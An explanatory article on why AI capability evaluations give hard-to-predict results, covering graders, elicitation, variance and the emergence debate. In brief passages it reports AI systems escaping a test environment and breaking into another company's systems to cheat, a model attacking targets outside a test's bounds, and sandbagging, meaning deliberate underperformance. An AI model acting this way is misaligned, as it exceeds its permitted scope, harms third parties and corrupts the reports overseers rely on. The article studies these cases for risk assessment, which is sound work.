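# Why AI capability evaluations give hard-to-predict results, and what this means for judging risk

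## What does a capability evaluation measure?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do when it tries. Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text and can now write software, search the web and complete long tasks on a computer. Models acquire these skills through training rather than having developers program each one, so developers learn what a new model can do largely by giving it tasks, from biology exam questions to simulated attacks on a company network. The results help developers and governments decide whether a model is safe to train further, release, or use inside the company that built it.

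Those results are hard to predict. A skill can seem to appear abruptly between one generation of models and the next, which researchers call emergence. Two models trained with the same recipe can get different results, and one model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in May 2026 that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model completed a simulated network attack called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and another called Cooling Tower in three of ten. An evaluator who had run each attack only once could have recorded any combination of pass and fail.

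### From a task to a score

An evaluation starts with a task, which is a single test with set inputs and success criteria. For example, the model might be given a program with a security flaw and have to repair it so that it passes a list of checks. The evaluator usually gives the model the task through a scaffold. A language model on its own only produces text. The scaffold is software that turns some of that text into commands, runs them, and feeds the results back to the model, repeating this until the model finishes or uses up its budget. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats the model and scaffold together as the system being tested.

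A grader scores each attempt at a task. The grader may be a program, a human expert or another language model with a marking guide, and it should check what the model did as well as what it said. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer that it has booked a flight, and the grader should check whether the airline's database contains a reservation. The share of attempts that pass is the success rate for the task, and the average over all tasks is the aggregate score, the percentage that people usually quote. Readers need to know how the model was tested to interpret that score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists, among other things, the exact version of the model, its settings, the tools and computing budget it had, and the wording of the prompts.

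Developers rely on these tests to judge risk because they have few other ways to learn about a danger before it does harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a weaker result than finding that the models would provide such help. Many developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and some write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many such arguments assume both that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot do harm with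 it, and that milder, precursor abilities will appear before the dangerous ones. Both assumptions go well beyond what a test score measures.

### Capability, propensity and ability

A capability evaluation measures what a system can do, whereas a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do. AISI has run both kinds on GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a capability result on a simulated network with stronger defences than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) examines a propensity, namely whether the model would attack targets outside the bounds of a cybersecurity test when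 instructed only to complete the test. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A model could do well on Zero Energy without ever attacking out-of-bounds targets, or could attack them constantly without success.

The difference also has a mathematical form. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, models the chance that a test-taker succeeds as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

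where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty the chance is one half, and more ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this curve cannot describe a propensity, because too much of a tendency can hurt as well as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one, which leaves a band in the middle where success is likely. Take their choice between $10 for certain, $30 with a 50% chance and $500 with a 1% chance. The options are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average. A reckless chooser goes for the $500 and a timid one takes the $10, and both may be perfectly able to do the arithmetic. So a low score can come from a tendency (to refuse, to give up early, to guess) in a model that has the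 ability.

A score can also differ from ability because the test is only a sample. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators can use statistics to estimate generalized accuracy from benchmark accuracy, but not to estimate performance in the real world. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably do about as well on similar questions, but an attacker's problems do not come from a question bank. A test's validity is how well it represents the real ability, and a larger sample of questions does not improve it. Bengio and colleagues mention multiple-choice tests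 on which models find the right answer through shortcuts, which inflates the score however many questions there are.

### What a pass proves and a failure does not

A model can do something if it succeeds under at least some conditions, so one real success is enough to establish a capability. Showing that a model lacks the capability would require ruling out success with every prompt, scaffold, budget and round of further training that anyone might try, and no finite test covers them all. In Barnett and Thiergart's terms, an evaluation sets a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

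In CyberSecEval 2, a software security test, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of programming flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation, and evaluators have no general way to tell when they have finished. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) uses the term "capability overhang" for abilities that models have but researchers have not noticed. A model might also underperform on purpose. Researchers have observed this behaviour, called sandbagging, in experiments.

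Failures still carry information. When GPT-5.6 Sol fails at Zero Energy in every attempt, with safeguards off and a specialist team running the test, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than one failure with a careless prompt. How much stronger depends on whether the evaluator is worried about people misusing the model or about the model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse by people, evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at eliciting a dangerous ability, which is demanding but possible in principle. They see no comparable standard for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

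A pass is also only as reliable as its grader. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes a case OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. Scores obtained this way don't measure the skill the questions were meant to test, although the break-in was strong evidence of a related skill. Graders can also mark good work as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the grader expected. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails a task in a hundred attempts out of a hundred, the task itself is most likely broken.

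### Where results vary

Results can vary at five levels, and these levels organise what follows.

1. The training run: random choices during training can leave two models with the same recipe and different skills.
2. The task: a model does better on some tasks than on others, so its score depends on which tasks the test contains.
3. The attempt: the same model can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time.
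4. The test conditions: prompts, tools, scaffold and budget all affect how much of its ability a model shows.
5. The analyst's choices: people decide how to grade the attempts, which ones to leave out and how to combine the rest.

An aggregate score folds all five into one number. An invented example shows how much can vanish when it does.

### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each score 50% on a set of ten tasks. The first always solves five of the tasks and never solves the other five. The second solves every task half the time. Now let each model make ten independent attempts at every task. The first model still solves five tasks. The second has a 1 − 0.5^10 chance, about 99.9%, of solving any given task at least once, so it will nearly always solve all ten.

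| | All-or-nothing model | Coin-flip model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 50% | 50% |
| Success rate on each task | 100% on five, 0% on five | 50% on all ten |
| Tasks solved at least once in ten attempts | 5 | 9.99 on average |
| Tasks solved in all ten attempts | 5 | 0.01 on average |
| Variance between tasks | 0.25 | 0 |
| Variance between attempts | 0 | 0.25 |

The coin-flip model is more dangerous if the user can retry, failed attempts have little consequence, and the user can recognise a success, because it would eventually do every task in the set. If a failed attempt raises the alarm, the coin-flip model gives an attacker an even chance of success, while the all-or-nothing model is certain to succeed if the attacker's task is among its five and certain to fail otherwise. The all-or-nothing model is more dependable, because a user who learns which five tasks it can do can hand those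 over and keep the rest.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also criticize accuracy scores for not separating predictable failure on particular tasks from random failure at the same rate. They propose, among other measures, one of outcome consistency, which is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on each task. Using the true success rates, the all-or-nothing model gets 1, the coin-flip model gets 0, and real cases lie in between. NIST found two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables of data, the models were fairly consistent on any one question and varied more from question to question. On problems about the validity of logical statements, they were less consistent on any one question and varied less from question to question.

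The mean is the average, which is 50% for both models in the example. The spread is how far individual results lie from the mean, and statisticians often measure it by the variance, the average squared distance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance of a model's results into a part that comes from differences between questions and a part that comes from different answers to the same question. Both models have a total variance of 0.25, which comes entirely from different answers to the same question for the coin-flip model and entirely from differences between questions for the all-or-nothing model. A distribution is bimodal when its values cluster around two separate points. The all-or-nothing model's success rates do this at 0% and 100%, so none of its tasks has a success rate near the 50% mean. The tail is the far end of a distribution, where the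 rare results are. If the coin-flip model goes through the ten tasks once, it has about a 1% chance of solving nine or more, while the all-or-nothing model always solves exactly five.

A confidence interval expresses how precise an estimate is. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of a study. Suppose a coin-flip model, which has a 50% chance of solving each task, and an all-or-nothing model, which always solves some tasks and always fails the others, each attempt ten tasks once and solve five. The usual formula gives both the same interval, very roughly 19% to 81%. Ten attempts per task narrow the coin-flip model's interval to about 40% to 60%. The all-or-nothing model's extra attempts add no information because they repeat its first results. Its score on these ten tasks is exactly 50%, but its score on similar tasks remains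 as uncertain as before, and only testing it on new tasks would reduce that uncertainty.

### Chance and missing knowledge

Before any testing, an evaluator who knew only the 50% scores would give either model an even chance on a given task, but the uncertainty is of a different kind for each model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but only the word's meaning can be looked up in advance. Uncertainty from inherent chance is called aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge is called epistemic. The uncertainty about the all-or-nothing model is epistemic, because a single attempt reveals whether it can do the task. For the coin-flip model it is aleatoric,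 because even a thousand attempts, which would establish the success rate closely, would not show whether the next attempt will succeed.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) add in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a shrinking error bar on an estimated rate reflects missing knowledge, even when the event itself happens by chance. They also say that what counts as chance often depends on how much the observer keeps track of. A die roll, for example, is random only to someone who ignores the exact motion of the die. The same is true of language models, whose answers vary largely because the software makes random draws. Fixing the draws can make an answer repeatable, though Wang warns that this works only for exactly the same model.

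Haußmann and colleagues also distinguish errors that more data cannot remove because they come from a faulty assumption. The GPT-4 Turbo result had this kind of error. Thousands more attempts with the old scaffold would have narrowed the interval around 5%, leaving it far below the 71% that the model could reach on a single attempt.

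## Do new capabilities appear suddenly as models grow?

The simplest way for a developer to guess what a larger model can do is to extend the trend in test results from smaller ones. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how well this works. Some found skills that small models almost entirely lacked and large ones had, with little gradual improvement in between. Others replied that much of the suddenness came from how the tests were scored.

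### Smooth loss, uneven skills

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over many tokens. The average falls along a smooth curve as developers add training text, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Researchers call these curves scaling laws, and developers use them to estimate a large model's loss before training it.

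Individual skills can be much less regular. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from several companies. In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%. Another example is MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects, on which guessing gives 25%. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, while the full Gopher, with 280 billion, scored 60%.

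Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting a model's individual skills, rather than its overall loss, with predicting the weather on a single day, which is harder than predicting the average for a season. Three-digit addition makes up a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so the skill can change quickly while the overall loss hardly moves. They conclude that harmful skills might arrive in the same way, and that tests on smaller models would give little warning.

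### Wei and colleagues' definition

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a graph, scores stay near random guessing up to some model size and then rise well above it.

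Many of the cases Wei and colleagues reported came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that researchers built together. On its arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much computation. Scores followed a similar pattern on unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The table gives some of the points at which Wei and colleagues saw scores rise above chance.

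| Test | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

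GPT-3's developers misjudged what more scale would do on Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. The developers suspected that the model's architecture or training objective was the problem, and proposed a different design. Google then scaled up PaLM, a model of the same general type as GPT-3, from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, and it beat chance without the redesign.

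The model sizes at which the skills in the table appear can differ between model families. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had scored at about chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A threshold that one company finds for its models may therefore be too high for another company's.

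### How scoring can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues had already noticed that scoring could partly explain the sudden jumps. When they measured LaMDA's loss on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, it fell as the models grew, even among small models whose test scores stayed at chance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned this observation into a mathematical model and tested it.

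Suppose that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, as loss(N) = (c/N)^a, where c and a are positive constants. The chance of getting one token right is then p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly too. But exact-match scoring gives a mark only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of a mark is

P(exact match) = p^L

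For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Correct tokens, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy p from 0.5 to 0.8 adds an average of three correct tokens but only 11 percentage points to the chance of a perfect answer, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 adds less than half a token and about 30 points. The effect is more extreme for longer answers. For a hundred tokens, the chance of a perfect answer is 0.6% when p is 0.95, 37% when p is 0.99 and 90% when p is 0.999. Real errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is an approximation.

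Small tests make the early part of the curve look flatter than it is. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question perfectly has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions. An evaluator would need around 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in another way. A model gets a mark if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other. If a wrong option stays at 35%, the probability of the correct option could rise from 10% to 30% without affecting the score, and then a small further change would earn the full mark.

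Schaeffer and colleagues first checked their account on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They kept the models' answers but changed the scoring to token edit distance, which counts how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. With this scoring, the sharp rise became a fairly smooth improvement. When they generated more test questions and went back to exact match, even the small models got some answers right, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts.

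Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench as a whole and found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had identified there by hand appeared under exact match or multiple-choice scoring. Both kinds of scoring are common, so this figure would be more informative with a count of how many tasks used each. Better evidence comes from the LaMDA models, whose outputs were public. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice scores jumped, the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. They also created jumps on purpose by testing whether image-recognition networks could classify several images in a row without a mistake. The networks had improved smoothly with size, but on this test they seemed to gain an ability suddenly.

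*AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, suggested that the findings of Schaeffer and colleagues could perhaps end the worry about unpredictable emergence. In their paper, though, they claim only that some reported emergent abilities seem to come from researchers' analysis of the results, not that language models cannot have such abilities.

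### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), disputes even the arithmetic result. Between the two largest GPT-3 sizes, accuracy on some problems still rises from under 10% to nearly 100%, and the survey argues that a logarithmic axis makes this rise look gentler than it is. The rise is large, but p^L predicts a large rise, so the objection weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' claim that emergence "evaporates" more than it weakens their explanation. The data are also too sparse to settle the shape of the curve, because Schaeffer and colleagues could query only four GPT-3 sizes, with none between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

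Berti and colleagues list several tasks on which scores jumped even though the scoring gave partial credit, including naming chemical elements and translating from French to English. The translation example is weaker than it looks because it was scored with BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU is itself uneven, since it can give zero to a perfect three-word answer for not containing a run of four words.

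Gu and colleagues, whose experiment the survey also describes, found jumps that are harder to attribute to the choice of measure. They trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. When the share of biographies was below a critical level, the models memorised almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above that level, they began to learn. A similar transition occurred as model size increased. Both transitions appeared in the loss on unseen text, the kind of smooth measure that is supposed to make jumps disappear. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together, though only in small models.

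### Plotting ability against loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by pretraining loss instead of size, because size is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. A small model trained on a lot of text can beat a large one trained on little. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved copies throughout training, and plotted each copy's scores on 12 tests against its loss. Models of different sizes fell on the same curve, so at a given loss, size made almost no difference to the scores.

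On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in both languages, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Du and colleagues write this as

score = f(loss) if loss < η, and 0 otherwise

where 0 stands for guessing, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. With the amount of training text fixed, the loss depends on size roughly as loss(N) = E + (N₀/N)^a, where E is a floor that no model gets below. Putting the two together gives a critical size of N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/a). This would explain why Wei and colleagues saw thresholds in size, and also why a smaller model can cross the same threshold with more training.

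The threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy on the two exams with the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they argue that this was not progress on the task. If the four options are equally often correct, a model that gives option A a probability of 100% on every question has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option 25% on every question scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer. Only scores below 0.75 are evidence of knowledge, and the models reached such scores only after their loss passed the threshold.

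This is a good reply to the view that every smooth improvement is early progress on the skill. Du and colleagues apply it to four of the BIG-Bench tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored, and conclude that only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing. That conclusion depends on their assumption about how the Brier scores had been scaled. Their own results also show a less abrupt change than the usual picture of emergence. The curve bends at the threshold, where learning becomes visible, and the scores then climb gradually instead of jumping.

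Losses are comparable only between models that use the same text and split it into tokens the same way, so other developers can't simply apply the 2.2 threshold to their own models. Du and colleagues also found the threshold by training models past it, which doesn't establish how far loss can help predict capabilities in advance.

### Is a smooth curve any use to an evaluator?

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about most of the published cases, the sudden curve might still be the one that matters for risk, because partial success at many harmful tasks achieves nothing. An exploit that is 95% correct may crash. Berti and colleagues make the same complaint about using edit distance to score arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724, an answer of 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000, which makes it useless to someone who needs the right total.

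Partial success is useful when a person can finish the job. An attacker with some skill may be able to repair an exploit that nearly works, so an evaluator who scores only complete successes would miss help the model already gives. The right scoring depends on who would use the model and how much they could fix.

A smooth measure is also less useful for forecasting if evaluators find it only after the jump. To forecast a jump with p^L, an evaluator must know beforehand that per-token accuracy is the right thing to track, how it will grow, and how many tokens the task needs. Even then, the formula magnifies small errors. If the forecast for p is 0.95, give or take 0.02, the predicted success rate ranges from 48% to 74% for a ten-token answer, and from under 0.1% to about 5% for a hundred-token answer. Most real tasks also have no obvious count of tokens that must all be right.

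A comment in the LessWrong forum thread *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* uses AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to illustrate the problem. Earlier programs relied on a search method whose progress had stalled, and that method alone never came close to human champions. It is easy to draw a line through their ratings afterwards and say that AlphaGo continued it, but the line would have been a forecast only if someone had drawn it beforehand and had a reason to trust it.

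This objection concerns forecasting and does not undermine the explanation of past jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that several well-known jumps reflected a quantity that was changing smoothly, which is a reason to look for such a quantity before training the next model. An evaluator who has found one, and has tested its predictions on models not used to choose it, is in a much better position to forecast new capabilities than one who has only pass rates.

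### The missing unit of capability

Calling any change a jump is also difficult to justify, because it implies that one improvement is larger than another. Comparing improvements this way requires a scale with equal intervals, like degrees Celsius, where going from 10 to 20 is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Test scores usually put models in a sensible order, but ten points at the bottom of a test may not represent the same gain in ability as ten points at the top.

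In the ten-token example, the biggest of the four improvements depends on the scale, and nothing in the models' answers determines which one was really the biggest. In percentage points of exact match, it is the last one, from 60% to 90%. Another common scale is log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), which item response theory uses for ability. On that scale the four improvements are 4.8, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.8, so the biggest is the first one, from 0.1% to 11%.

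Time horizons raise the same problem for the most advanced models. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If each extra minute were an equal gain in capability, this one upgrade would have added more than all earlier AI research combined. If each doubling were an equal gain instead, the upgrade added about 1.3 doublings, compared with about eight between one minute and 293. Minutes are the natural unit for measuring how much work people can hand over to a model, but that does not make them units of intelligence.

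The objection undermines the claim that capability in general leapt, or that progress sped up, when the only evidence is that a line on one chart got steeper. It doesn't undermine every claim about emergence, because changing the units can stretch or squeeze a curve but can't reverse the order of two models or turn a flat stretch into a slope. Du and colleagues found that exam scores stay at chance until a model's loss falls below a certain level, then rise, and that finding would hold in any units. So would the fact that one model completes a task its predecessor never did.

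### Abrupt, unpredictable, consequential

Researchers still disagree about whether new capabilities appear suddenly, partly because "emergence" has several meanings. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces emergence as sudden, then adds that the suddenness is contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) lists several meanings in use, including any skill that a model picks up without specific training for it, whether or not the skill appears suddenly. It helps to separate three claims about a new capability, because evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

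Whether a curve looks abrupt depends on what is measured and what it is plotted against. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that many abrupt curves become smooth when performance is scored differently, though Gu and colleagues have shown that some do not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump remains when the metric, prompt or subset of questions changes, and whether something inside the network changed as well. The choice of models also matters. Sun and Wang, whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, analysed thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve tests. But individual model families could still change suddenly, because changes at different sizes can produce a smooth curve for the whole population. Even among training runs that differ only in their random seed, some can show a sudden change while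 others do not.

Whether a capability is unpredictable depends on what the forecaster knew and which method they used. Water boils abruptly but at a known temperature, while a skill can improve gradually and still surprise everyone because nobody tested for it. In a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei puts the difficulty of extrapolating from smaller models first among the reasons emergence matters. The history of Word in Context supports him whether the improvement was abrupt or gradual, since the people who knew GPT-3 best drew the wrong conclusion from its failure on that test.

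How much a change in capability matters depends on what people can do with it. Unscrambling words showed one of the sharpest jumps in 2022, but it mattered to almost nobody. The Astra models' successes on AISI's Zero Energy network, where GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, matter far more. A pass-or-fail result like this would look abrupt even if the newer models were only slightly better at each step of the attack. Finding out that the improvement was gradual would help AISI anticipate what the next model can do, but it wouldn't make the network's owner any safer.

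## Why can models trained the same way differ in what they can do?

Researchers usually draw an emergence curve through one trained model per size. A jump between two sizes is therefore also a difference between two training runs, each of which is partly random. The software fills a new network with random numbers and shuffles the training text. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs with the same code, data and settings but different seeds produce different models.

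Models trained the same way end up with nearly identical loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when a model with 300 million parameters was trained five times, the loss had a standard deviation of about 0.008. Changing only the starting parameter values, or only the order of the training text, produced almost as much variation as changing both. But any one skill barely affects the loss, so such models could still differ a lot in what they can do.

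### Hundreds of runs of the same recipe

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked for such differences in small models trained on one of two tasks. In the counting task, the model gets two numbers and has to write out every number from the first to the second. Training examples had up to 30 numbers, and the test had 60. In the addition task, the model trained on sums of up to 35 digits and was tested on adding 40-digit numbers, writing the answer backwards with markers for the digit positions. Both tests measure whether the model has learned a general procedure or only one that works at familiar lengths. For each network size, the team trained 250 copies on counting and 200 on addition, changing only the random seed.

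At many sizes the scores were bimodal, with some copies solving most of the long problems, others solving almost none, and few in between. A researcher who trained one copy at each size could therefore get very different curves depending on the random seeds. With some seeds the curve stayed low and then rose sharply, and with others it rose almost in a straight line.

On the addition task, the most common score among the copies jumped from low to high at a certain model size, much like a published emergence curve. The mean score of all copies rose more gradually, as did the share of copies that scored above 20% and the mean score of those successful copies. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the jumps are real for individual models, each of which has either learned the procedure or not, but that the size at which a jump appears depends partly on luck. The probability of learning the skill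 changes smoothly with size.

That probability doesn't rise smoothly from the start. Single-layer models trained to count never managed sequences longer than those they had trained on, however wide the network, although they were nearly perfect at the trained lengths. On addition, successful copies appeared fairly suddenly once the network had enough layers or attention heads (components explained below). Each skill does seem to require a minimum network size, but that minimum can be well below the size at which most copies succeed, so training one copy per size is a poor way to find it.

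The probability that a model learns a task can also fall as models get larger. When Zhao and colleagues widened their four-layer counting models, the mean score dropped for a while, because fewer copies learned to count, and then recovered. The copies that did learn kept getting better as width increased. An evaluator with one model per size might have concluded that larger models were simply worse at counting.

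Because exact-match scoring can create jumps by itself, Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, based on the worst token in each answer:

error = average over test problems of max(−ln p₁, −ln p₂, …, −ln p_L)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position i. This error changes smoothly as the probabilities change, whereas an ordinary average over the tokens could bury a single fatal mistake among many correct digits. The addition models still fell into two groups. On counting, the failed copies were more spread out, but they remained visible as a separate bump at the sizes where the split was strongest.

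A third experiment, on grammar, shows that two models can get the same score on one test and opposite scores on another. The models learned to turn statements into questions. From "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A model that moves the first auxiliary verb produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" This rule and the correct one both fit all the question examples in the training data, so a test made of similar examples can't show which rule a model learned. When Zhao and colleagues tested 80 copies of a six-layer model on sentences where the rules give different answers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The mean score doesn't always change gradually, though. When the team instead varied the share of training sentences that favoured the correct rule, the mean jumped from near zero to about 80%.

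### How a steady rise can look like a leap

An invented example shows how the counting and addition results arise. Suppose that a successful run scores 80% on a test and a failed run scores 5%, whatever the size of the model. Only the chance p of a successful run depends on size, and it rises through 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five sizes. The mean over many runs is then

mean = 80p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 75p

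| Model size | Chance of a successful run | Mean over many runs | Developer A's only run | Developer B's only run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 27.5% | 5% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 42.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 70% | 57.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 90% | 72.5% | 80% | 80% |

The mean rises by 15 points at each step. Developer A, who trains one model per size, sees no sign of the skill at the first three sizes and then a jump of 75 points. Developer B sees the skill appear, disappear and then reappear. If the runs are independent, the chance of a single jump, at any of the four steps, and no reversal is about 57%. The chance of at least one reversal is about 41%. In the remaining 2% of cases, all five runs fail or all five succeed.

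Developer A's fourth model has a 70% chance of scoring 80%, although after three failures A might reasonably extend the flat line and expect another 5%. A doesn't know how other runs at the first three models' sizes would have turned out. More questions on the test would not help, because A's measurements of those three models are already right.

Single runs are most misleading in the middle of the size range, where about half of them succeed. The variance between runs is 75² × p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is largest when p is one half and close to zero when almost all runs fail or almost all succeed. At the middle size, the standard deviation is 37.5 points, and no model scores near the mean of 42.5%.

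### Eighty restarts of Qwen2.5

Counting and addition are very different from what evaluators usually test, so Zhao and colleagues also tried MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Training a capable model from scratch hundreds of times would have cost too much. Instead, they took two finished models from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, and replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole network further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this with 80 different seeds for each mixture they tried, although an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

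When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most copies of the smaller model scored close to 0%. At 10%, the copies split into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Once the share was above 20%, all 80 copies scored around 25% or better. The larger model reached the same result at 10%. More relevant data and more parameters both made failed runs rarer.

Guessing would score 25% on this test, so the copies that scored near 0% were mostly failing to answer in the required form. The split is therefore mainly between models that learned the multiple-choice format and models that didn't, though some in the upper group scored above 25% and had evidently recovered some knowledge. This makes the result weaker evidence that models gain knowledge or reasoning by chance. The experiment also simulates only part of the luck in a real training run, because all the copies inherited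 the same lower layers.

With 10% MMLU data, the smaller model's loss on the MMLU questions was also bimodal, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). This shows that the two groups were not an artefact of scoring by accuracy. The loss on the general training text formed one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so a developer who watched only that loss could not have seen that some copies could answer the MMLU questions and others could not.

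### How chance decides what a model learns

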